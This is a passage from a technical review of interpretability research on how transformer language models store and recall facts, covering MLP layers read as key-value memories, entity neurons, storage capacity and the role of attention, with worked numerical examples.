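Cancelling attention caused only a modest loss in GPT-2 XL, whereas recall in Pythia collapsed without attention layer 0 or 1. This may be because Geva and colleagues cancelled attention in only ten of GPT-2 XL's many layers, and the others could still carry information from "Eiffel" to "Tower". The attributes rate is also a less demanding measure, since it counts any related word, and one token of a name may be enough to suggest several. Naming an athlete's sport, as Pythia had to do, usually takes the whole name.

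The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, so a rising attributes rate could mean that the vectors become easier to read rather than richer. Geva and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the rate is low at the embeddings and keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens is more reliable. A more basic problem is that the rate counts words related to the subject, whether or not they are correct attributes. GPT-2 XL's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The rate is therefore good evidence that early MLP layers add material related to the subject, but weaker evidence that they add correct attributes.

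Models that take images offer a check that doesn't depend on the vocabulary. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used patching to show that early MLP and attention layers mattered at the name's tokens in every language model it covers. In three LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, these early layers did not matter when the entity came as a picture, although they did in the underlying language models when the name came as text. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the early layers mattered for both pictures and names, so the exception is specific to how the LLaVA models feed images into the network.

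### A reduced model for athletes and their sports

Nanda and colleagues studied how the neurons in these layers look up facts. They chose 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football and gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", each preceded by one example about the golfer Tiger Woods. To exclude most lucky guesses, they kept only the athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

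The Google DeepMind team first looked for a better way to read the vector than the logit lens. One attention head in layer 16 mostly reads the last token of the name and raises the logit of the right sport. The team multiplied this head's weights by the unembedding rows for the three sports to get a linear classifier, a set of three directions that gives each sport a score. The classifier needed no training on athletes, and it reads the vector much as the network does. When it replaced everything after layer 16, it still identified the right sport for 98% of the athletes.

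The same classifier, applied to earlier layers, was right about 90% of the time by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. It worked almost as well when the model had seen only the athlete's name, without the word "Fact" or the golf example. This is direct evidence that the lookup happens even when nothing else in the prompt points to sport.

The team could then discard most of the network. In the reduced model, attention layers 0 and 1 combine the name's tokens, MLP layers 2 to 6 process the combined name, and the classifier predicts the sport from the result. This model reached 85% accuracy on all names and 86% on two-token names. Guessing among the three sports would give about 33%, and the full model gets all of these athletes right. Adding later MLP layers raised accuracy to 94%. The team believes those layers mainly strengthen a representation of the sport that earlier layers have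 already produced.

This left the unusually well-defined problem of explaining how five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, turn a sum of two token vectors into a sport.

### Two hypotheses about the neurons

The simplest hypothesis the Google DeepMind team tested was single-step detokenization, in which each neuron performs an AND directly on the tokens of the name and outputs all the facts the model has stored about the athlete. Under this hypothesis, each neuron serves several athletes, because one neuron per athlete would be wasteful. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to "Tim Jordan", but every athlete activates a different combination of neurons, so the neurons' errors cancel out and their contributions to the correct facts add up.

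If this were right, the five layers could work in parallel, because no neuron would need the output of another. But accuracy fell when the team cut the connections between the MLP layers, especially those from layer 2. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about a person. To test this, the team took nine facts about Michael Jordan, ablated the neurons one at a time and compared the effects. Different facts generally depended on different neurons. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year he entered the professional league and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both are years.

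Another test measured where the AND takes place. For a neuron's activation, or any other number in the network, the team defined the non-linear excess as

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(other first name, other surname)

where E is the average over names of that kind. A pure AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and anything that merely adds evidence from the two tokens gives 0. For each neuron, the team calculated how much excess its own σ function created and how much of this went directly to the attention head that reads the sport. For the median athlete, this accounted for only about 23% of the excess in the final sport score. Most of the work of combining the tokens had taken place earlier, so there must be intermediate steps. The calculation involved several subjective choices, and the team doesn't want to rely on it heavily, but it agrees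 with the other two tests.

According to the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, the first MLP layers act as a hash function, which turns similar inputs into codes that look unrelated. These layers would turn "Michael Jordan" into a code that doesn't resemble the code for "Michael Smith", and later layers would match the codes to sports. In the strict version, the hashing layers contain no knowledge, so a classifier trained on their output to predict the sport should do no better than chance, and the layers should treat famous and unknown names alike.

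Neither prediction held. A newly trained classifier was right about 50% of the time on the joined tokens, before any of the five MLP layers. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones as early as layer 1.

A weaker version of the hypothesis, partial hashing, survived testing. The Google DeepMind team measured how far each MLP layer departs from an additive pattern, in which the layer's outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan have the same sum as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most layers scored 60 to 70%, where 0% means the pattern is intact and 100% means it is gone. These scores fit partial hashing, but a layer could also break the pattern while doing something else. The team says the weaker version is really hard to falsify, which also limits how much it explains.

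The team did find one neuron with a recognisable role, in layer 5. A randomly chosen baseball player activates it more strongly than a randomly chosen other athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its output with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", and it is only one of 50,000 neurons. The team said its attempt to explain the five layers had ["mostly failed"].

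### Does memorisation leave anything to explain?

The Google DeepMind team then argued that the failure may be due to the task. In a pure memorisation task, earlier examples don't help with new ones. For example, knowing which team LeBron James plays for is almost no help in predicting Donovan Mitchell's. The researchers distinguished microfeatures, which identify a single example ("is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("first name is George"). If a macrofeature helped to predict the answer, the task would allow some generalisation and would not be pure memorisation.

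The intermediate states of a network doing pure memorisation can therefore contain only macrofeatures that don't affect the answer, or arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures, such as a neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. The shortest description of such a mixture is the list of its values. So no circuit diagram could give each step a meaningful label, except trivially, by writing out the whole table.

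The argument holds when facts are entirely arbitrary, but real facts seldom are. A name's origin gives some information about the sport, and some surnames are so closely tied to one athlete that their embedding already encodes the sport. The 50% accuracy on joined tokens shows that this happens in Pythia. The team calls such cases memorisation with rules of thumb and expects to find meaningful intermediate features for the rules but not for the exceptions. The argument also doesn't rule out some overall organisation in the table. For instance, the neurons might act as an ensemble of many weak predictors, even if no single prediction makes sense.

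In the comments on *Fact Finding*, LawrenceC agreed that there might be no good mechanistic explanation to find, but pointed out that the post on memorisation contained no trained models, although the introduction mentioned a toy model that had been just as hard to interpret. The team replied privately that it had run several toy experiments but left them unpublished because the results were all negative. WCargo asked whether the five layers might repeat the same computation with different overlaps between features, each making the answer more certain. Nanda answered that the layers depend on one another, because cutting the connections between them does damage.

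Roger Dearnaley proposed retraining only the five MLP layers to change one athlete's sport, then checking which weights had changed. Nanda objected that this couldn't distinguish changing the old fact from adding a new one that overrides it. Another commenter questioned the premise that each fact is stored independently, since a model might store a new fact by linking it to one it has already stored, as people do with mnemonics. If so, there would be intermediate steps to find, but they would differ from fact to fact.

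### Single neurons for famous entities

Nanda and colleagues thought that using one neuron per entity would be easy to interpret but highly inefficient. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for such neurons, which they call entity cells. They gave seven models many prompts about each of 200 popular people, places and other entities. For each entity, they ranked all MLP neurons by how strongly and consistently they responded at the last token of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities.

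Suppressing the layer-2 neuron for Barack Obama reduced a normalised score for recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in a question with the placeholder X, gave X the average vector of many entities, and switched on one entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer from the name, its top five predictions included the right answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a different entity's neuron. Misspellings of Obama's name and translations of "Paris" mostly led to the same neurons as the usual forms.

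This is hard to reconcile with the Pythia result, where different facts about Michael Jordan depended on different neurons. The models may differ, since Yona and colleagues found much weaker effects outside Qwen2.5-7B. They also used strong interventions, suppressing a neuron by multiplying its activation by as much as −3, which subtracts its usual contribution several times over instead of just removing it. For the placeholder test, they chose the strength that worked best for each entity.

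Not every neuron stands for one entity. In their list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, which suggests that some of these neurons respond to a word within the name. Still, the results weaken the case for giving up on neurons altogether. A neuron for Obama would be a microfeature, as the memorisation argument allows, but finding one would still reveal a useful step between the tokens and the facts.

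### The layers that one fact needs

Another approach is to ignore the neurons and find out which layers have to process a name before the model can answer. In June 2026, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg used two operations to do this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, with 2,000 facts for each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

The lock operation copies the vectors at the name from a given layer into every higher layer, so the name receives no further processing. If the model still completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", the later layers were unnecessary at that position. The earliest layer that passed this test averaged 4.61 of 32 in Llama and 7.97 of 36 in Qwen, although some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers.

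The isolate operation tests whether the model needs all the layers up to that point. It sends the name through a few chosen layers and fills the gaps with vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. In the worked example, locking succeeds at layer 9. The search then sends Merkel's embedding straight into layer 5, but the model outputs "English", the language of Bill Gates. Sending the embedding into layer 4 works, and the resulting vector can go straight into layer 8. Layers 4 and 8 form a minimal path, meaning that the computation fails if either is left out.

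Most facts needed several layers, on average about five in Llama and seven in Qwen. Llama skipped at least one layer before the end of the path in 33.1% of cases, and Qwen did in 78.6%. But the average was only 0.7 skipped layers in Llama and 2.0 in Qwen, so the gaps are smaller than the paper's title implies. The results rule out retrieval by a single layer, at least for most facts.

Hochman and colleagues then continued the search past the layer where locking first succeeds. They found a different path to the same answer for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much later, on average at layer 13.93 in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen. Later layers can therefore do the lookup too, even if a name reaches them with little earlier processing.

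It is unclear whether the unperturbed model uses the alternative paths at all. Hochman and colleagues say they could be "degenerate remnants of the training process". The search favours late paths, because it always makes the longest jump that works. When the researchers filled the gaps with copies of the vector from the path, instead of vectors about another person, the alternative paths ended even later, at layers 17.73 and 20.87, but the number of layers needed hardly changed. So the number of layers needed seems to be a fairly stable property of the models, while the depth of an alternative path depends on how the experiment is done.

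They also tested whether the model identifies the entity before it retrieves the attribute. They inserted the name's vector into a separate prompt designed to make the model write out the full name. The model did so at some point along only 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. A model may therefore find Merkel's language without first forming a representation from which it can write out "Angela Merkel". This is evidence against a universal identity step like the one entity cells suggest, although the test could miss an identity stored in another form.

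### Why the measured depths differ

The lookup appeared at different depths in these experiments. Causal tracing peaked at layer 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, about a third of the way up, while locking succeeded within the first fifth of Llama and the first quarter of Qwen.

| Method | Model | Layer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | GPT-2 XL | 15 of 48 | Where one clean vector restores the most probability |
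| Attributes rate | GPT-2 XL | High at 40 of 48 | How many related words the vector resembles |
| Sport classifier | Pythia 2.8B | 6 of 32 | When a linear readout gives the right sport about 90% of the time |
| Lock | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.61 of 32 on average | When the name needs no further processing |
| Lock | Qwen3 8B | 7.97 of 36 on average | When the name needs no further processing |

Locking finds the first layer where the vector is good enough, while tracing finds the layer with the largest effect. A vector can be good enough long before it is at its best. In Pythia, for example, later MLP layers appear to strengthen the representation of a sport that is already readable. Locking also keeps all the lower layers clean, whereas causal tracing leaves the lower layers and the other tokens of the name noisy. A clean vector restored very early at "Tower" can therefore pick up noise from "Eiffel"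 in the next few layers, which moves the peak to a later layer.

Locking also depends on the clean lower layers. When Hochman and colleagues kept the locked vector in the higher layers but replaced everything below it with vectors about another person, the model no longer produced the answer for 44.5% of Llama's facts and 56.05% of Qwen's. In those cases, the rest of the network had also been using the name's vectors from earlier layers. The average of 4.61 therefore marks the layer where processing of the name can stop, but the vector there often doesn't contain everything the model uses.

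## How MLP weights hold an association and how training puts it there

An MLP layer can add "Paris" to the vector at "Tower" only if its weights already link the monument to the city. Those weights form two matrices, W₁ and W₂, which stay the same for every prompt. Patching and ablation don't show how these matrices can hold thousands of separate facts, or how training arrives at the right numbers.

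### One key and one value per neuron

The formula for an MLP layer is easier to interpret as a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = sum over neurons n of σ(kₙ · x) × vₙ

Here kₙ is the neuron's row in W₁ and vₙ is its column in W₂. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls them the key and the value. They are unrelated to the keys and values of attention heads. The key determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value is the vector the neuron then adds to the residual stream. In the simplest case, one neuron would hold one fact, with a key that matches the Eiffel Tower and a value that raises the logit of "Paris".

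"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied what keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each of 160 neurons, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 pieces of training text that activated the neuron most. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower nine layers, most patterns concerned the wording, such as text that ends in "substitutes". Topics were more common in the higher layers. For example, one neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

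The values were harder to interpret. The researchers applied the unembedding to each value and compared its top token with the word that came next in the text that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the layers above, the match rate rose to only 3.5%, though this is still far more than the 0.0004% expected by chance. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that reading an MLP this way gives results about as interpretable as those from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into features.

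These findings do not show that a single neuron stores a fact. "Television shows" is a topic rather than a specific fact, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's total output differed from the top token of every individual neuron's value, so the layer's prediction came from a combination of neurons.

### One memory for the whole layer

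Meng and colleagues instead treat W₂ in the same layer as a linear associative memory, an idea that Kohonen and Anderson each published in 1972. The key is now the full list of neuron activations, σ(W₁x), which has 6,400 entries in GPT-2 XL, and the value is the vector W₂ returns for it. Under this view, a fact is a pattern across all the neurons, so individual neurons don't need to have a meaning.

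A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how one matrix can hold two facts. Let the Eiffel Tower have the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 0), which stands for Paris. Let the Colosseum have the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 1), which stands for Rome. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap considerably.

The simplest recipe multiplies each value by its key to make a small matrix, called an outer product, and adds the matrices up:

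W = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]] = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

Multiplying W by the Eiffel Tower's key gives (1, 0.6). The 1 is Paris, as intended, but the output also contains 0.6 of Rome. In the same way, the Colosseum returns (0.6, 1). For keys of length 1, the general rule is:

output for fact i = value i + sum over other facts j of (key j · key i) × value j

Every stored fact therefore leaks into every other one in proportion to the overlap of their keys.

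Least squares removes the leak. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V, then look for the W that brings WK as close as possible to V. The solution is W = VK⁺, where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K, and for these two facts it gives:

W = [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]]

The Eiffel Tower now returns (1, 0). The Colosseum returns (0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8, 1.25 × 0.8), which is (0, 1). The negative weight cancels the 0.6 that comes from the overlap between the Colosseum's key and the Eiffel Tower's. Meng and colleagues assume that W₂ behaves like such a memory, and their editing method, ROME, adds a new key-value pair to it. They do not show that training finds this solution.

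### More facts than dimensions

A matrix can return arbitrary values exactly only if no key is a weighted sum of the others. In two dimensions, at most two keys can meet this condition. Suppose the Kremlin has the key (0, 1), which equals 1.25 times the Colosseum's key minus 0.75 times the Eiffel Tower's. Any matrix that returns Paris and Rome exactly must then return 1.25 × Rome − 0.75 × Paris, or (−0.75, 1.25), for the Kremlin, regardless of which vector represents Moscow. In GPT-2 XL, the limit is 6,400 keys per layer. With more keys than that, least squares can only spread the error over the stored facts.

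However, a language model can answer correctly without producing the exact vector, as long as the right token gets the highest score. Let Moscow be (−0.8, 0.6), and score the Kremlin's output by its dot product with each city. Moscow gets 1.35, Rome 1.25 and Paris −0.75, so the answer is right although the vector is not Moscow's. The other two landmarks also score highest with their own cities. This result depends on the vectors chosen, and with Moscow at (0, −1) the same matrix would give "Rome". But in a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of random directions are nearly at right angles, so each unrelated fact adds only a little interference, and much of it cancels out. A matrix can therefore hold far more associations than it has dimensions if small errors in each are acceptable, which is superposition applied to stored facts.

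### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, took the per-neuron reading further and looked for the neurons that express a particular fact. They used BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank, and 27,738 facts with several wordings each. To score a neuron, they raised its activation in 20 steps from zero to its normal level and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer:

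score = normal activation × average slope of P(answer) along the way

As defined, a neuron's score approximates how much probability the answer would lose if that one neuron were set to zero. For each wording of the prompt, the method keeps the neurons that score at least a fifth of the maximum. It then discards neurons that too few wordings share, which is meant to remove those that respond to grammar or to a specific word in the prompt.

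An average of 4.13 neurons per fact remained, partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the sharing threshold until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect.

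The neurons also responded to the fact in text from the web. The neurons for Dublin as the capital of Ireland were most active on sentences that described it as the capital, and much less active on one about visiting Ireland's "famed city".

Most of the neurons Dai and colleagues found were in the top layers, whereas causal tracing points to the middle of the network. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Dai and colleagues looked only at the position of the blank, where the model predicts the answer. An MLP neuron at that position could be strengthening an answer that attention had already brought from the subject, rather than storing the fact itself.

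Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They gave BERT sentences in which "this" or "that" must go with a singular noun and "these" or "those" with a plural one. The search found a plural neuron for every pair of "these" or "those" with a noun. It found a different, singular neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". These neurons were as localized as the ones for facts and lay in the same upper layers.

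When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, words such as "both" and "several" became less probable. So did "scattered", which is not grammatically plural ("scattered rioting" is correct) but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron tracked words that tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Zeroing it overturned at most 5.2% of the model's answers on any of the grammar tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite other researchers' tests, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the desired answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

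The grammar result is a serious problem for the name "knowledge neuron", because the search finds any neurons that raise the probability of a word. It is weaker evidence against the idea that MLP weights store facts. If a fact is a pattern across thousands of neurons, as in the linear memory, switching off four of them should weaken the answer without overturning it, which is roughly what both groups observed. Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as knowledge. Niu and colleagues expect a model that knows a fact to recall it when the question is reworded with synonyms and when it is reversed. A memory that maps one vector to another can store a correct association without meeting that standard.

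### Two bits per parameter

Measuring how much a network can store is easier than finding where it stores it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated up to 20 million fictional people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because the attributes are random, the amount of information is known exactly. It is about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on biographies of these people, and used each model's errors to calculate how many bits it must have stored.

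After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models held about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Capacity was almost the same for deep and shallow models and for several architectures. At that rate, 100 million parameters could hold the attributes of roughly four million people. With only 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the content of the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks.

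That extrapolation assumes clean data. When seven out of eight training tokens were useless text, the models stored 20 times less about people they had encountered 100 times. With a marker at the start of each useful passage, comparable to the name of a reliable website, they stored only two times less. For people encountered 1,000 times, the useless text reduced the amount stored by only a factor of 1.3. Other papers also give different estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Morris and colleagues' estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and Lu and colleagues' estimate that memorising all of Wikidata would take around 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

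Attention weights can evidently store facts too, although MLP layers seem to learn them faster. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models without MLP layers and found that, after 1,000 exposures to each fact, they stored as much per parameter as models with MLP layers. With only 100 exposures, leaving out the MLP layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. These results don't show where an ordinary model, which has both attention and MLP layers, stores its facts.

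### What the proofs establish

The measured two bits per parameter doesn't explain why capacity should grow in proportion to size. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that the sum of outer products from the Eiffel Tower example can achieve nearly proportional growth. If keys and values are random directions in d dimensions, a single d × d matrix can give the right answer the highest score for close to d² facts, or nearly one per weight. For vectors of 1,000 entries, that raises the limit from 1,000 facts with keys at right angles to nearly a million, up to a logarithmic factor.

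The theorem assumes that the vectors are random, which those of a trained model are not, and that every subject has a different answer. The Eiffel Tower and the Louvre break the second assumption because both are in Paris. Interference from every other landmark there then adds to that city's score, and in the worst case capacity falls back to about d. Nichani and colleagues show that a two-layer MLP can store a number of facts nearly proportional to its number of weights, even if many subjects share an answer.

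They extend the result to a one-layer transformer, which must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and produce the answer. It can reach perfect accuracy if there are enough attention weights or enough MLP weights to store all the facts, provided that attention can also find the relevant tokens. In their experiments, small trained transformers could make up for fewer MLP weights with more attention weights, in line with the finding of Allen-Zhu and Li. They also prove that no method can store the facts much more compactly. Picking one of M equally likely answers takes log₂ M bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 cities, so a network needs at least N log₂ M bits to store N such facts.

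These results prove that suitable weights exist. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) gives an explicit recipe that needs fewer weights. A Hebbian memory, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, is built by adding up outer products. The recipe passes each key through two random matrices, multiplies the results entry by entry, and builds the last matrix as a sum of outer products with the transformed keys. In effect, this squares the overlap between keys, so in the example the Eiffel Tower's unwanted 0.6 of Rome would shrink to about 0.36, while the correct 1 stays at 1. Smaller overlaps shrink by a larger factor, for instance from 0.1 to 0.01, so many more facts fit before interference outweighs the correct answer.

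Garcia and colleagues prove that, for random, evenly spread vectors, this MLP stores F facts with a number of weights proportional to F log F. This matches the theoretical minimum if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, but at limited precision their construction needs an extra logarithmic factor in total bits. Clustered vectors, like those in real language models, require more weights the more crowded they are.

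They also consider the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, it is 0.4 for the plain sum, 0.64 with squaring and 1 for least squares. A margin barely above zero is enough to produce the right answer if the MLP receives the exact key. But attention delivers a slightly noisy version of the key, and in their tests a transformer became reliable only once the smallest margin was well above zero.

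Another theorem in the paper states that any MLP is equivalent to a more general kind of Hebbian memory. The stored values in the theorem are the MLP's own outputs, so the theorem would hold equally for an MLP with random weights that had learned no facts. It offers a way to describe a layer but doesn't identify what the layer has stored. Even the best version of the construction needed 6 to 10 times as many weights as an MLP trained by gradient descent to hold the same facts. The proofs and the construction show that an MLP can store facts efficiently, but they don't show whether a model such as GPT-2 XL arranges its facts in this way.

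### Is recall a different operation from combining features?

Beckmann argues that these results point to a general operation, feature recall, in which a single feature triggers the retrieval of others and the weights contain what is retrieved. For example, an image network that has detected a circle might recall the digits that contain one (0, 6, 8 and 9). This differs from the usual account, in which a neural network builds complex features from simple ones and its weights specify the pattern to look for. An image network detects the circle this way, by combining edges in the right arrangement. An MLP layer could do both, with W₁ combining "Michael" and "Jordan" and W₂ then retrieving basketball and the Chicago Bulls.

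Beckmann acknowledges the difficulty that recall and combination both describe the same arithmetic. One can compute a matrix product one output at a time, as a weighted combination of all the inputs, or one input at a time, as a stored list of numbers that the input scales up or down, and the result is the same. On the weaker version of the argument, recall and combination are therefore just two useful ways of looking at a layer.

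To defend a stronger version, Beckmann proposes a measurement for each output feature:

connectivity ratio = largest incoming weight ÷ sum of all incoming weights (ignoring signs)

A ratio near 1 means that one input contributes most of the output, which suggests recall, and a ratio near 0 suggests combination. The ratio must be computed from weights between features rather than between neurons or raw coordinates. In the least-squares example, the row of W that produces Paris is (1, −0.75), which gives a ratio of 0.57. The weights from the features "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum" to "Paris" are 1 and 0, which gives a ratio of 1.

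Beckmann had not tested the ratio on a trained model, and it can misclassify factual recall. If a hundred landmarks each lead to Paris with the same weight, the ratio for Paris is 0.01, which would count as combination even though each link is a separate act of recall. A measure based on outgoing weights, or on how many inputs must be active together, might avoid this. For now, the difference in kind between recall and combination is a proposal.

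### Varied wording makes a fact retrievable

The capacity figures apply to models trained on many different sentences about each fact. An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) shows what happens without this variety. The study used 100,000 fictional people with six attributes each. A model first learned to predict all their biographies, then was trained on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" The study then tested whether the model could answer the same questions about the other half.

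| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Given the text of a biography up to an attribute, the model in the first row predicted the attribute's first token more than 99% of the time. Yet it could not answer questions about the biographies, and neither more training nor a larger model fixed this.

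Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a simple classifier to read the attributes from the model's last layer at different points in a biography. With only one fixed biography per person, the employer was almost unreadable (about 2%) until the word just before it. The model had linked the employer to the combination of details before it, such as the birth date, university and field of study, so a question that contains only the name doesn't trigger recall. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, all six attributes were almost perfectly readable right after the name, because only the name preceded the employer every time.

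In the recall experiments, the Eiffel Tower's city may be available at "Tower" partly because the training text mentions the tower in many different sentences. The same architecture can also store a fact in a form that the name alone does not retrieve. There is less reason to expect subject enrichment to work the same way for obscure subjects that appear in a single document.

When only some of the people had varied biographies, answers about the rest improved too, so the model seems to learn a general way of attaching attributes to names. Mixing questions into the training from the start also helped. Even with one biography per person, the model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people who had not appeared in any training questions.

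### A plateau before recall appears

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed an eight-layer model as it learned similar biographies, and tested it on each person with wordings it had not seen for that person. The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned which answers are common, such as which cities occur as birthplaces. Its performance then plateaued at the level achievable without information about any individual. It began to link people to their attributes only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

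Nichani and colleagues prove that a much simplified transformer goes through a similar stage during training, in which it responds to the relation and ignores the subject. If it were asked for the capital of France at that stage, it would name the capital of a random country.

The model's attention changes during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues saved the attention weights that a model computed at different stages of training (the weights between positions, not the learned matrices), then trained a new model from scratch using those saved weights. With weights from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. With weights from very early in training, it learned more slowly than with those of an untrained model, probably because early attention concentrates on the relation and neglects the name.

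Their explanation is that training corrects the network by sending the error at the answer back along the paths that produced it. Until attention connects the answer's position to the name, little of the correction reaches the MLP layers at the name, where the fact should be stored. So the model has to develop the route for retrieving facts before it can store many of them. Having a few people appear very often in the training data can speed this up, because the model can develop the route on them and then use it for everyone else. Training on a small group first and then on the whole population increased how much the model knew at the end.

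The same study also found that when the researchers continued training the model only on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Its attention weights hardly changed. A small MLP with no attention showed the same collapse on a simple association task, which points to the MLP memory as the cause. In the linear memory, each new outer product adds interference to every stored fact whose key overlaps with the new one, which may explain the collapse. Including some of the original biographies in the later training reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop.

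These models were small and learned little besides biographies. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied the training of OLMo-7B, an open model trained on ordinary text, using its published intermediate versions. They classified each attention head and MLP layer by whether it contributed to predictions in general, to those about a particular entity, to answers for a particular relation, or to a single fact. Early in training, the model relied mostly on general components, many of which later specialised. Some components changed roles even after the model had begun to answer reliably. Attention heads changed the most, while MLP layers were more stable. A head that helps to recall the Eiffel Tower's city in one version of a model may have a different role in a later version, even if both answer "Paris".

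## How attention brings the requested attribute to the last word

The enriched vector at "Tower" encodes the monument's city, its country and many other attributes, but the prompt requires only one of them. Attention has to move that attribute to the last word, "in", either directly from "Tower" or through a word in between, and the words "is in" have to influence which attribute it moves.

### Blocking attention to the subject and the relation

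Geva and colleagues located these transfers with attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity. The corresponding weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. They did this to all the heads at the last position, nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The vector at "Tower" stays intact, but attention can't carry information from it to the last position in those layers.

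Blocking the subject's tokens reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%, for example from 0.50 to 0.20. The effect was strongest in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in lower layers. So the last position receives critical information about the relation first and about the subject later. Blocking the relation in only one layer of GPT-2 XL made no significant difference, which suggests that this information arrives over several layers.

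Part of the 60% drop comes from blocking attention to the first position. These models depend heavily on attention to that position, whatever word is there, and in "The Eiffel Tower is in" it belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues blocked the subject without blocking the first position, the drop was up to 40%, and the two peaks still appeared in the same order.

Knockout can also underestimate how much the answer depends on the subject, because information may reach the last word indirectly. If the vector at "is" has already picked up the city from "Tower", blocking attention from "in" to "Tower" doesn't stop the city from reaching "in" through "is".

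The researchers also tested which of the subject's tokens matters. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction was usually preserved when the last position could attend to only the last subject token. When it could attend to only an earlier one, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50 to 100%. This supports the role of the last subject token more firmly than causal tracing does, because the ranking of tokens in causal tracing depended on the type of corruption and the metric.

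### How often attention supplies the answer

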